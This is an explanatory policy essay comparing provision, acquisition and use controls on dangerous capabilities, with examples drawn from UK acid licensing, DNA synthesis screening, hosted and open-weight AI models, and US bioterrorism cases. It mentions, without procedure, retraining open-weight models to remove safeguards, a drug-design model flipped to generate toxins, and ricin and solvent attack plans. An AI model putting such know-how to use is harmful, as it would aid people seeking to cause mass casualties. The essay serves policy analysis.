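# Where to place controls on access to dangerous capabilities: provision, acquisition or use

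## Three points at which access to a dangerous capability can be controlled

Some materials, tools and services give people the means to do serious harm on purpose. Examples include a sample of a deadly virus, a strand of made-to-order DNA that carries part of that virus's genetic code, and an artificial intelligence (AI) model that can find security flaws in other people's software. Nearly all are dual-use, meaning they have legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. Vaccine researchers need the virus, and a hospital's security staff need to find flaws in its software before an attacker does. Outright bans would prevent these legitimate uses, so laws and company policies mostly try to keep dangerous capabilities from the few people who would misuse them.

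A rule that controls access to a dangerous capability must bind someone at some step between the capability's supply and its misuse, called the control point. The rule can bind the supplier, the person who acquires or holds the capability, or the person who uses it. The choice affects how early the state can intervene, what it must prove, and how much the rule burdens people who meant no harm.

### The path from supplier to harmful act

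For example, a chemical company sells a bottle of acid to a customer. The customer or someone else then keeps it, perhaps for years. In rare cases, someone uses it to hurt people.

A provision control sets rules for the company on whom it may supply, with what, and after which checks. It applies up to the moment of supply. An acquisition control requires the recipient to have a permit, a registration or a background check to obtain or hold the thing. A use rule applies to the person who acts, and prohibits only harmful use, or possession with proven intent to cause harm. The ban on possession with intent can be enforced before any harm occurs, but only with evidence of what the holder was planning.

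Controls are classified here by who bears the duty, who is sometimes not the person being checked. When a company has to ask customers for a passport, the check is a provision control, because the company is in breach if it doesn't ask, even though the customer has to produce the document. Identity checks by AI companies are also provision controls, because the developer carries them out and a user without an account has no duty yet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a list of safeguards from an association of AI developers, lists these checks under "access control", its heading for measures that govern who can use a model and which of its capabilities they can reach.

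Harris (2019), in *Dual Use Threats*, instead groups controls on biology by their aim: preventing the development and possession of weapons, controlling access to materials and information, promoting safe handling, and assessing the riskiest research before it starts. This is a good way to check for unaddressed dangers. But it can put a seller's duty and a buyer's permit in the same group, because both can control access, and a prosecutor has to tell them apart to know whom to charge.

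Possession needs its own rule because rules on selling and buying don't cover everyone who holds a dangerous material. Most holders bought it, but someone with a bottle of acid may have made it at home, found it in a disused workshop, stolen it or inherited it. None of these involves a supplier, so a control on provision doesn't apply. A rule against acquiring the acid without a permit might cover someone who made or stole it, if a prosecutor can show when and how they got it, but it is harder to apply to someone who inherited the acid and never set out to acquire it.

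A possession rule is the form of acquisition control that covers anyone who holds the item, however they got it, including people who bought it lawfully before the rule existed. Britain began requiring a licence for stronger sulphuric acid in 2018. According to the Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors*, the offences of acquiring and supplying it took effect on 1 July, and those of possessing and using it on 1 November. People who already had some therefore had four months to apply for a licence or get rid of it.

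### One purchase under three regimes

Suppose a printmaker named Ilse orders a litre of strong nitric acid to etch copper plates, and a man named Karl places the same order with the same supplier to make explosives. The checks they meet below are real and come from Britain's rules on explosives precursors, the chemicals that bomb-makers can use as ingredients.

The first example is a country that has only a use rule. Ilse and Karl can both buy acid without any check by the supplier. The police can move against Karl once they can prove an attack or an intention to commit one, which means finding a written plan, messages about a target, or the other ingredients laid out next to the acid. Having the acid is not enough to prove intent, since Ilse has it too. If Karl talks to nobody and writes nothing down, the police may have no evidence against him until the explosion.

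In a country with only a provision control, the supplier does the checking. The Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* lists the checks for a trade customer. The seller records a name and address, checks photo identification, takes a statement of the customer's trade, judges whether the chemical fits that trade, and keeps the record for 18 months. A seller who is unsure must refuse the sale and report it within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who insists on cash, will not say what the product is for, or turns down a lower concentration. Ilse's order fits her trade, so she gets her acid. Karl may give himself away, or he may have prepared a convincing story about copper plates.

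To punish the supplier, the state only has to show that it skipped a check or failed to report, without proving anyone's intent. The state can also act very early, because a report can reach the police before the supplier hands over the acid. But the report gives the police only a lead on Karl. If the supplier believes his story and he leaves with the acid, he breaks no rule by keeping it, and the supplier's only remaining duty is to keep its records.

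An acquisition control applies even earlier, before Ilse has spoken to any seller. She applies for a licence and pays a fee (£39.50 in the 2023 version of the guidance). The Home Office checks her criminal record and her health, and it automatically refuses the application if a safer alternative exists for the use she has named. The licence lasts at most three years and specifies which substance she may have, at what strength and in what volume. Karl can apply and risk refusal, or skip the application and look for a careless seller. If he has a clean record and a plausible hobby, he may well get the licence, because checks on his past and his health cannot reveal what he plans to do.

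This regime differs most from a use rule in the evidence it requires. To convict Karl of holding the acid without a licence, the state needs the bottle, a measurement of the acid's strength, and proof that he has no licence. It does not have to prove that he had a target or a plan. This holds only if the law covers possession. If it covered only acquisition, an officer who found the bottle in Karl's garage would still have to establish how it got there. Because the state does not have to prove a plan, Ilse commits the same offence as Karl if she forgets to renew her licence and leaves the acid in a cupboard, and she faces the same maximum of two years in prison.

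Britain uses both regimes. A trade customer only has to pass the seller's checks, but a member of the public needs a licence, which the seller must inspect. The Home Office tells sellers to ask members of the public for the licence and photo identification, check that the two match, confirm that the licence covers the substance, strength and volume, and record the sale on the back of the licence. This inspection is a provision control because the duty falls on the seller, but it enforces an acquisition control, the buyer's licence. A single sale to an unlicensed member of the public can produce two offences, one by the seller and one by the buyer.

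Permits for buyers and checks by sellers work much better together. If no seller checks the permit, the control depends on the buyer's honesty until someone happens to find the substance. A seller who has no permit to check must decide whether to believe a stranger's story. *Control of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland* lists restrictions on acquiring, possessing and using certain substances, a licence for the user, a duty on sellers to verify that the customer is entitled to buy, and a requirement to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

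### Controls before harm and sanctions after it

Licences and checks apply before anyone gets hurt, while punishment and liability (a court's order that somebody pay the victims) come after an attack. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes the whole sequence as a "Misuse Chain", in which a person obtains the capabilities needed for the misuse and carries it out, the misuse causes harm by some route, and then others respond. Provision and acquisition controls apply when the person obtains the capabilities, and the penalties in a use rule apply mostly at the response stage.

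Other measures fall between these two and limit the damage without restricting anyone's access. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, give the example of AI-made pornographic images of real people who did not consent. A developer can control the capability by blocking its image generator from producing sexual content. Platforms can reduce the harm by identifying the images and stopping people from sharing them. When people use such systems to make explicit images of children, the courts can punish them and the company can close their accounts.

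A rule can carry a punishment whether it acts before harm or after it. A seller who supplies acid to Karl without asking for a licence can go to prison even if Karl pours it down the drain the next day. That penalty enforces a control before harm, because the missing check triggers it. The penalty for a bombing applies because the bombing happened. It may still deter some attacks, although fear has little effect on someone who expects to escape detection or die in the attempt. Liability can also work before harm, because a company that might have to compensate victims has a reason to question its customers even where no statute specifies what to ask.

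Some measures connect the two sides. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that an AI company could make text from its system traceable to the user who requested it, so that police could follow it up with a warrant. The trace wouldn't block the request, but it would make a later sanction more likely and so might deter misuse. The record of the sale on the back of Ilse's licence works the same way. Closing an abuser's account also connects the two sides, because it responds to one misuse and makes the next harder.

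### What four kinds of supplier hand over

The acid seller hands over a bottle and has no further role. Suppliers of other capabilities may hand over something that multiplies, or may never hand over the thing itself. These differences affect how long a provision control can keep working.

A pathogen culture collection stores living strains, frozen or freeze-dried, and supplies vials of them to laboratories for research, testing diagnostic kits or developing vaccines. The collection can check customers before it ships a vial, but it has no control over the material afterwards. The recipient can grow more of the organism and pass some on. Many pathogens also exist in other laboratories, in infected people and animals, or in soil, so a person can acquire one without ever being a customer of the collection.

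A customer of a DNA synthesis company sends a genetic sequence as a computer file, and the company makes and ships the matching strand of DNA or RNA. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) says this service has become much more accessible and affordable in recent years. The customer may already have the information, for instance from a public database, and the company turns it into physical material. Because the company sees the complete order before making anything, it can carry out two checks, which the Frontier Model Forum describes together. In sequence screening, it compares the order with databases of pathogen sequences. In customer screening, it verifies the buyer's identity, institution and research purpose. After the order ships, the company is in the same position as the acid seller.

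A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Users reach it over the internet, through a chat application or an interface that lets their own programs send requests. The model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, stay on the servers. Because the developer supplies each answer separately, it can keep making decisions about access long after it has accepted a customer. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it can still monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds customer screening and the enforcement of usage policies. Users keep the answers they have already received but never hold the model, so a rule on possession has little to apply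 to unless someone steals the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

The developer of an open-weight model makes one decision about provision, when it releases the weights as a file that anyone can download. Whoever has the file can then run the model privately, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and give copies to others. Websites that host the file can take it down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that many safety procedures assume a developer who can restrict access, watch how people use the model or withdraw a release, and that the developer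 loses those powers after an open release. However, the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from those models to come mainly from well-resourced malicious actors.

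## What decides where a control works best

Some suppliers keep control of a capability while the customer uses it, and others lose control once they sell it. This difference matters when choosing where to place controls, but it doesn't settle the choice. For decades, economists of law have studied the more general question of whether the state should regulate a risky activity in advance or wait for harm and make whoever caused it pay.

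### Regulating before harm or suing after it

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares safety regulation with tort liability, under which victims sue for damages. Shavell identifies four factors that decide between them: whether the state or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits the typical accident, while activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints.

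Liability is attractive because it can lead people to take the level of care that is best for society without an official having to work out what that level is, as a regulator who orders precautions in advance must. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows this with a short model. Someone spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises x + p(x)h. If the person must always pay h after an accident, that total is also his own expected cost, so he chooses that level.

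The model describes carelessness, so it fits a seller who skips a check and sells nitric acid to Karl, the would-be bomber, but it fits Karl poorly because he wants the harm to happen.

Shavell's later work adds an option between regulation and lawsuits. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell 1993) sorts legal methods partly by the stage at which someone intervenes, and *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003) explains when intervention at each stage works. The state can prevent an act, punish the act whether or not it does harm, or wait and punish the harm. Refusing Karl a licence prevents an act, while prosecuting him for unlicensed possession or an attempted bombing punishes one.

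### The four factors in a mass-casualty attack

Controls often work better at a later stage, because the state knows too little beforehand to judge the danger. Shavell gives the example of a live wire left exposed. If the state cannot tell how likely a passer-by is to step on it, a penalty for the injury works better than a penalty for leaving the wire there, because the injury is evidence of danger. Similarly, a state that cannot predict which people carrying guns will threaten others may do better to punish the threat than to ban carrying. The state has reason to act earlier when it knows more than the private party, for instance when officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not.

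Government scientists can usually judge how deadly a virus is, which is a reason to prevent mass-casualty misuse by controlling the virus itself. But only the buyer knows what he intends to do with it, which is a reason to wait until he does something that reveals his intent. Waiting is safe only if that act comes well before the harm. Police may have a moment to disarm a man who brandishes a gun, but someone who releases a pathogen may give no warning.

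Limited ability to pay, however, favors penalizing the act rather than waiting for harm. Economists call an injurer "judgment-proof" when he could not pay in full for the harm he causes. Shavell imagines an act that brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 100. Liability for the harm deters him only if he has assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50, which equals his benefit. A penalty of 100 that is sure to follow the act deters anyone with assets of at least 50.

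The gap widens as harm becomes rarer and larger. Suppose a DNA company has assets of £10 million. A screening system would cost it £100,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of supplying an attacker from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If an attack would do £100 billion of harm, screening prevents £9 million of expected harm a year, ninety times its cost. But the company can lose no more than £10 million, so screening reduces its own expected losses by only £900 a year. Fear of lawsuits won't persuade it to buy the system. If it were certain to be fined more than £100,000 for failing to screen, it would buy the system, and it could afford to pay such a fine.

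Karl's money matters even less. Shavell argues that prison is used partly because people who commit crimes often have few assets, but prison is limited too, since a life sentence is no longer for ten thousand murders than for one.

Shavell's remedy for injurers who sometimes escape liability is to raise the damages. If an injurer who causes harm h has a probability q of having to pay, damages of h/q bring his expected payment back up to h. If the courts reach one polluter in four, they should charge that one four times the harm. This fails for a mass-casualty attack, because the injurer cannot pay even h. The chance of escape may also be high. Shavell notes that food poisoning can be hard to trace to its origin, and that cancers after a nuclear leak may have other causes. After a deliberate outbreak, investigators would have to rule out a natural one, find the person responsible, who may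 be dead by then, and establish who supplied him.

Administrative cost, the last of the four, again favours waiting until harm occurs, because most dangerous behaviour injures no one and a liability system handles only the cases where someone is hurt. Shavell guesses that penalising all the behaviour that could lead to ordinary accidents would produce at least a thousand times as many cases. Prevention can still be cheap when one barrier covers everybody. Fencing a reservoir costs less than posting guards to catch polluters, but putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be far too expensive.

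For mass-casualty misuse, uncertainty about intent and the cost of checking still count against early controls. But later controls lose most of their deterrent effect because the injurer cannot pay and may escape, and damages cannot bring back the dead. This is a good argument for acting before harm occurs, though it doesn't show at which step. The argument rests on hypothetical cases, and Shavell calls much of his discussion conjectural.

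He expects the state to combine methods, and uses fire safety to show why. Regulators require sprinklers, which an inspector can easily check. Liability gives a restaurant owner a reason to remove oily rags from the cupboard, where an inspector may never see them. Licence checks and the threat of lawsuits can complement each other in the same way.

### The trade-off between preventing misuse and permitting use

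Anderljung and Hazell consider the same choice for AI. Their Misuse Chain runs from acquiring a capability, through the harm it does, to society's response, and they generally prefer to act late in the chain. If someone asks a model for the most effective ways to hack a particular network, the developer often cannot tell whether the user is a criminal or a security professional. Anyone who intervenes later can also see what the user did with the answer.

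Early controls can therefore hit whole classes of legitimate use. In Anderljung and Hazell's example, a developer who forbids a model to produce any text about violence also stops it from helping with fiction that mentions violence. Some people conclude that the law should regulate only uses, but Anderljung and Hazell do not. They call the problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and propose estimating it as a product of four ratios:

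(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The first two ratios form the Value Ratio, which compares the harm from misuse with the value of legitimate use. The last two form the Targetedness Ratio, which measures how much more the control reduces misuse than legitimate use. (Anderljung and Hazell's paper inverts the Targetedness Ratio at one point, but the equation fits their claim that a high ratio is good.) When the Value Ratio and the Targetedness Ratio are multiplied, the numerator is the harm that the control prevents and the denominator is the legitimate value that it destroys. A result above 1 therefore means that the control does more good than damage, before counting the cost of running it.

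OpenAI's early 2023 classifier for AI-written text had low targetedness. It caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, a ratio of just under three to one. Anderljung and Hazell doubted that this was targeted enough to use against fraudulent messages.

They think that restrictions on a capability are most justified when some or all of three conditions hold: the potential harm is severe, measures at later stages don't work well enough, and someone can restrict the capability without much effect on legitimate use. Nuclear weapons meet the second. Defending against them is difficult and relying on retaliation risks escalation, so states try to stop them from spreading. DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothing from photographs, meets the third. It had so little legitimate value that society would have lost almost nothing if a control had made it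 useless.

One of Anderljung and Hazell's case studies is MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules and normally penalises toxicity. In 2021 two researchers reversed its scoring so that it rewarded toxicity instead. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Protecting a whole population from an unknown poison is very hard, and punishment after an attack comes too late. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour hosting such models, blocking highly toxic designs, logging the outputs, and approving researchers who need those designs to develop countermeasures. They add that controls on chemical synthesis probably matter more, because a toxin has to be made before it can harm anyone.

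Their other case is spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to a particular victim while posing as someone the victim trusts. The text can look just like a marketing email, so a developer who tries to block it will also block legitimate messages. A filter on the victim's email account can use more information. It can detect, for instance, that the sender's address closely imitates one in the victim's contact list, and it works whether or not AI wrote the message. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think the most effective measures against spear phishing may come at this later stage.

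The weakness of their equation is that its inputs lack reliable estimates, and they call for research to provide them. This matters most for catastrophes, where the Value Ratio multiplies a very small number of misuses by a very large harm, and two careful analysts could disagree by a factor of a thousand on either figure. The equation is still useful for identifying which disagreement drives a dispute about access.

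### Checks in series, and ways round them

Controls at different points can reinforce one another. Suppose, for illustration, that a licensing office stops 90% of malicious applicants, and that sellers independently stop 50% of those who get a licence. The office lets through 10%, and the sellers let through half of those:

0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

Only 5% obtain the acid. The second check would stop only half of all malicious buyers on its own, but adding it to the first still halves the number who succeed.

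This multiplication works only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. If Karl's story about etching copper plates convinces the licensing office, it may well convince the seller too. In the worst case, everyone who gets past the office also gets past the seller, so the second check adds nothing and 10% still obtain the acid.

The arithmetic also assumes that the only route to the acid passes through both checks. If a second supplier sells it without checks and every malicious buyer knows this, the share who obtain the acid returns to 100%. Raising the licensing office's catch rate to 99% would make no difference, because those buyers no longer need a licence, so effort is better directed at the second supplier.

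In practice, some people will not find the other route or will not dare to use it. If 30% of the people the checks stop succeed elsewhere, again for illustration, the total is 5% plus 30% of 95%, or 33.5%, compared with 5% if none of them did and 100% if all of them did. Studies of controls on firearms and drug precursors have tried to measure how many people switch. In the toxin case, Anderljung and Hazell think it is worthwhile to reduce the number of people who can cause harm, even if a few can train their own models.

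A step that every route shares is therefore an especially good place for a control. People might design a poison with a hosted model, design one with a model they trained themselves, or copy one from a textbook, but they all need chemicals to make it. Much of the export control system connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts those chemicals and their precursors rather than information about them.

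### One malicious applicant in 10,000

An accurate check can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags if very few applicants are malicious. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a capability and one of them is malicious. The check detects malicious applicants 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. It will flag about 100 legitimate applicants and probably the malicious one, so anyone it flags has less than a 1% chance of being malicious.

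When misuse is rare, even a check with a low false-alarm rate flags many more legitimate applicants than malicious ones. This is called the base-rate problem. Catching more of the malicious applicants does little to fix it. With 10,000 legitimate applicants and a 1% false-alarm rate, a check that caught every malicious applicant would still flag 100 legitimate ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to 10.

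Whether 100 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm the misuse would do. If the check blocks everyone it flags, Anderljung and Hazell's equation puts the break-even point where one misuse does about 111 times as much harm as one legitimate use does good (9,999 legitimate applicants divided by the 90-to-1 ratio of detection to false alarms). A mass killing far exceeds that threshold, but an insulting picture may not. The calculation assumes that a refusal prevents the misuse. If the malicious applicant goes to the supplier who asks no questions instead, the control prevents nothing, and no amount of potential harm justifies turning away the 100 legitimate applicants.

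A flag can lead to a phone call or a request for a reference instead of a refusal, so a legitimate applicant loses an hour rather than a project. Suppose a reviewer looks at everyone the check flags, clears 95% of the legitimate people, and mistakenly clears 10% of the malicious ones. Only about five legitimate people lose access, but overall detection falls from 90% to 81%. The licensing office and the seller in the earlier example make the opposite trade-off, because either can refuse an applicant. Few malicious people get past both, but if each wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate applicants, nearly 200 in 10,000 lose access.

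Checking only the applicants who want the dangerous version of a capability reduces false flags without reducing detection, provided the malicious applicants are among them. If only 200 of the 10,000 applicants want that version, and the malicious one is among them, checking only those 200 wrongly flags about two people. Developers of hosted models can also judge a user's pattern of use instead of a single request. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a user who repeatedly produces suspicious outputs is more likely to be misusing the model than one who does so once.

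### Five criteria for choosing a control point

These arguments give five criteria for comparing control points: the number of suppliers relative to holders, how well anyone can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, what substitutes are available, reversibility, and who bears the burden.

A provision control works best when there are few suppliers and many holders. The state can inspect 20 companies more cheaply than it can license their 100,000 customers. That advantage shrinks as the number of suppliers grows, and a malicious buyer has more sellers to try. For illustration, if each of five sellers independently has a 50% chance of refusing Karl, he has about a 97% chance of getting the acid from at least one of them. The sellers could counter this by reporting refusals, but a licensing office solves it more directly because its refusal applies at every shop that checks licences. If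 many people already hold the thing or can make it themselves, only a possession rule covers them, and the state then has many people to police.

How well anyone can tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones depends on what reveals the danger. If the item reveals it, as when a customer orders DNA from a known pathogen, the supplier is well placed to notice. If the person's history reveals it, a licensing office with access to criminal records can see more than a shopkeeper can. If only conduct reveals it, as in spear phishing, an early check will mostly catch the wrong people. Anderljung and Hazell observe that detection works best when offenders don't know the method, just as speed cameras work best when drivers don't know where they are. But secrecy is unfair to honest applicants, because it prevents them from learning why a check flagged them and how to put it right.

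Strict controls are best suited to things that an attacker cannot replace but most other people can. A restriction achieves little if malicious users have a good substitute, and it places little burden on legitimate users who have one. Britain checks whether legitimate users have a substitute, and refuses an acid licence when a safer alternative exists.

Where a control works best depends partly on whether the harm and the decision to supply can be reversed. When a bank can refund a victim of fraud, society can give more people access and correct its mistakes later, but it cannot do that with deaths. A developer who can withdraw access to a hosted model can start with a light check and tighten it if a user behaves suspiciously. An open release or a vial of virus cannot be reliably taken back, so the supplier has to make its checks beforehand.

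Cost matters because the person who could prevent the harm often isn't the one who suffers from it. United States law reduces this problem for credit cards by letting customers challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which, as Anderljung and Hazell note, gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. The victims of a mass-casualty attack, by contrast, mostly had no part in the original sale. A supplier who pays for careful checks to protect them may lose customers to one who doesn't, unless the law imposes the same duty on both. Even then, a fixed cost of compliance is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one, and controls also affect people who never buy anything. If academics lose access to advanced AI models, for example, society becomes less able to discover those models' flaws.

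## Rules on use, and the gap before misuse

A use rule spares legitimate users from permits and suppliers' checks. Until the mid-1990s, US federal law relied mainly on such rules to stop people inside the country from misusing pathogens. Several criminal cases from that decade show what police and prosecutors could do under them.

### Two offences that depended on purpose

The *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990) made it a crime in the United States to develop, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The offence became section 175 of Title 18 of the United States Code and carried a maximum penalty of life in prison. Congress did not want to obstruct research, so it defined "for use as a weapon" to exclude possession for protective or other peaceful purposes.

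Section 2332a covered the use of a weapon of mass destruction, including a disease organism or a toxin, as well as threats, attempts and conspiracies to use one. In 1996 Congress extended section 175 to threats, attempts and conspiracies too.

Neither section applied to possession alone. At a May 1999 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Commerce's *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999), committee chairman Tom Bliley said that anyone, including felons and members of extremist groups, could lawfully keep anthrax or the Ebola virus in a basement without telling a federal agency. The government could convict them under section 175 only by proving that they intended the material for use as a weapon.

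### Three vials of plague in a glove compartment

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes bubonic plague, from the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland, the world's largest repository of microorganisms. Robert Burnham, chief of the FBI's domestic terrorism section, told the House Committee on Commerce that the company sent the vials and became suspicious when Harris telephoned to ask about them. It consulted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the authorities recovered the vials from the glove compartment of Harris's car.

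Burnham said that Harris had neither the training nor the facilities to handle plague safely, but that he had broken no law by possessing it or keeping it in his car. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*, he was first charged with receiving stolen property, which carried at most 18 months in jail. Federal prosecutors later charged him with wire fraud for fraudulently using a laboratory registration number to place the order. He pleaded guilty to one count and received 18 months' probation in April 1997.

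Harris's explanation shows why section 175 was of little help. Burnham said Harris claimed to be writing a training manual for the Aryan Nations. But the book described in The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* was presented as a guide for families on what to do before and after a germ attack, and Harris told the judge he was a scientist and harmless. A jury that believed him could have found his purpose protective, and the 1990 definition excluded protective purposes. The police also found carbines and blasting caps at his house, but those did not prove that he planned to use the plague as a weapon.

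The wire fraud charge depended entirely on his lie to the supplier. Someone who grew the same bacteria from an infected animal would have had no supplier to deceive. Tests showed that the bacteria he ordered had lost much of their potency, so the order was less dangerous than it first appeared. But prosecutors would have had the same difficulty with a deadly strain.

### Thomas Leahy's ricin

Thomas Leahy of Janesville, Wisconsin, made ricin, a poison from castor beans, in his basement. *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Thomas C. Leahy, Defendant-appellant* (Kanne, 1999), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how the authorities found it. Leahy shot his stepson in the face in November 1996. During the investigation, his wife brought the police castor beans, gas masks, books on poisons and a spray bottle of unidentified liquid. The ricin weighed 0.67 grams and was only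 about 4% pure, but the authorities estimated it could kill about 125 people.

There was far more evidence of intent in Leahy's case than in Harris's. Leahy's wife said he had told her he was going to poison his mother. His sister said he had talked of putting a "killer virus" on razor blades and posting them to his enemies. Even so, Burnham testified that it would have been hard to prove Leahy intended to use the ricin as a weapon. According to The Seattle Times' *Bioterror suspects hard to find* (2001), Leahy's lawyer said his client wanted the poisons to rid the neighbourhood of rodents.

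The spray bottle changed the case. It held nicotine sulfate, an ingredient in insecticides, mixed with a solvent that carries substances through human skin. Three sprays might have killed someone. Pest control could explain the nicotine sulfate but hardly the solvent. Prosecutors added charges for the mixture and for the bottle as a delivery system, and Leahy then pleaded guilty to the original charge of possessing ricin as a weapon.

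The courts also struggled to decide how severely to punish someone who had not yet used the poison. Section 175 had no sentencing guideline, so the trial judge started from the one for illegal firearms, which gave 41 to 51 months, and raised the sentence to 151 months. The appeal court found the increase unreasonable, partly because Leahy would probably have received less for an attempted poisoning that killed nobody. The Seattle Times reported that his sentence was later halved.

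Two other ricin cases show how much depended on evidence other than the poison. Four members of the Patriots Council, an anti-government group, planned to smear ricin and the same solvent on the door handles of a federal marshal's vehicle. The FBI discovered the plan, and a court convicted all four. Thomas Lavy drove from Alaska into Canada with guns, $98,000 in cash and a container of powder that he readily told Canadian customs officers was ricin. They kept the powder and let him go. The FBI later arrested him and found castor beans at his home, but he killed himself in jail before trial. Burnham told the committee that Lavy had made no clear threat, and that possessing ricin was not in itself a federal offence.

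### What the police could seize but not punish

The gap was narrower than some of the testimony implied, because two provisions let the government act without proving that the owner planned an attack. Section 176 let it seize any biological agent whose type or quantity had no apparent peaceful justification, with a warrant or, in an emergency, without one. The owner could recover the material by showing that it had a peaceful purpose and that the amount was reasonable. Section 177 let the government ask a civil court for an order forbidding someone to make or keep such material.

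But these powers helped only after someone had found the material, and no law required its holder to report it. Even after seizing it, the police might have no offence to charge, so the holder could go home and start again. Harris's later history shows how little control the authorities had. In February 1998 the FBI arrested him and William Leavitt in Las Vegas. A witness said Harris had claimed to have enough anthrax to "wipe out the city", but the material turned out to be harmless. The Justice Department (1998) moved to dismiss the charges but continued to pursue Harris for violating his probation, which he was serving only because he had lied in the plague order.

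James Reynolds, who led the Justice Department's terrorism section, asked the House committee for a way to intervene earlier. He said that by the time someone had made a biological weapon, it might be too late to prevent the attack. He wanted Congress to punish people for possessing biological agents without a peaceful justification, as it had done for toxic chemicals in October 1998. Congress eventually did so, after regulating transfers between laboratories.

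The evidence for acting earlier had limits. Burnham reported that FBI investigations into weapons of mass destruction rose from 37 in 1996 to 181 in 1998. However, over three-quarters of those opened in 1998 and early 1999 involved threats to release a biological agent, and the country had not yet had a major incident involving an actual release. Committee member Bart Stupak argued that biological weapons were extremely difficult to make effective and that most criminals who used biological agents had been laboratory workers attacking personal enemies. He feared that nuclear-style security would drive laboratories out of research on infectious diseases, which killed over 100,000 Americans a year.

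### When an AI user commits a crime

Section 175 covers biological agents, toxins and delivery systems, but not AI models or the text they produce. A person can therefore ask a model how plague spreads, or download an open-weight model and retrain it to stop refusing such questions, without committing the offence. A developer's usage policy may forbid both, but a user who breaks it normally loses only their account. The seizure power in section 176 does not cover models either, and seizing one copy of an open-weight model would leave all the others in circulation.

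Suppose Karl, the would-be bomber, turns to poison and asks a hosted model how to make ricin. He intends to kill, but under federal law an attempt generally also requires a substantial step towards the crime, and reading and planning usually count only as preparation. Ordering the poison, however, can be a criminal attempt to acquire it, whether or not any arrives. In *United States v. Le* (2018), the Second Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld the conviction of a man for attempting to acquire ricin. He had tried to buy it online under a false identity, for the stated purpose of helping to commit murder. He was sentenced to 16 years for this and related crimes, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Affirms Conviction Under Biological Weapons Act*.

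Buying ingredients can be enough for a conviction if prosecutors can prove what they were for. In 2025 a Wisconsin man, James Morgan, received 29 months in prison after keeping ingredients for a chemical weapon and threatening a large-scale attack, according to Civic Media's *Wisconsin man receives two-year prison sentence for intending to create chemical weapon* (2025). The Justice Department said the chemicals were commercially available and that he had obtained them to make chemical weapons.

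Conspiracy can apply earlier than attempt. If Karl and a friend agree to poison someone, they may be guilty once one of them takes even a small step to carry out the agreement. But conspiracy requires at least two people, and a model does not count as a person. If Karl gets the help he once needed from a chemist from a model instead, he avoids a conspiracy charge and has no accomplice who might report him. A threat can be a crime as soon as he makes it, even if he has no poison.

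Hacking follows a similar pattern. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies when someone breaks into or damages another person's computer, or attempts or conspires to do so. Asking a model to find flaws in software on one's own machine is ordinary security work. The offence begins when the user turns the result against someone else's system. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies sooner, making it an offence to obtain a program or data with the intention of using it for hacking. Like section 175, that rule covers acquisition but still requires the prosecutor to prove a purpose, and a security tester may have obtained the same program.

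AI may make a purpose easier to prove than it was in the 1990s, because users often tell a model what they want and why. A man was convicted on statements of this kind in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Levenderis* (2015). He first told the FBI that the ricin in his freezer was ant poison, but later admitted what it was and that he had thought about using it to kill his stepfather, among other plans. A conversation with a hosted model could provide similar evidence if the developer has kept it and the police know to ask. But a careful user will claim to be a researcher, and a model running on his own computer need not send a record to anyone.

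### The case for regulating uses

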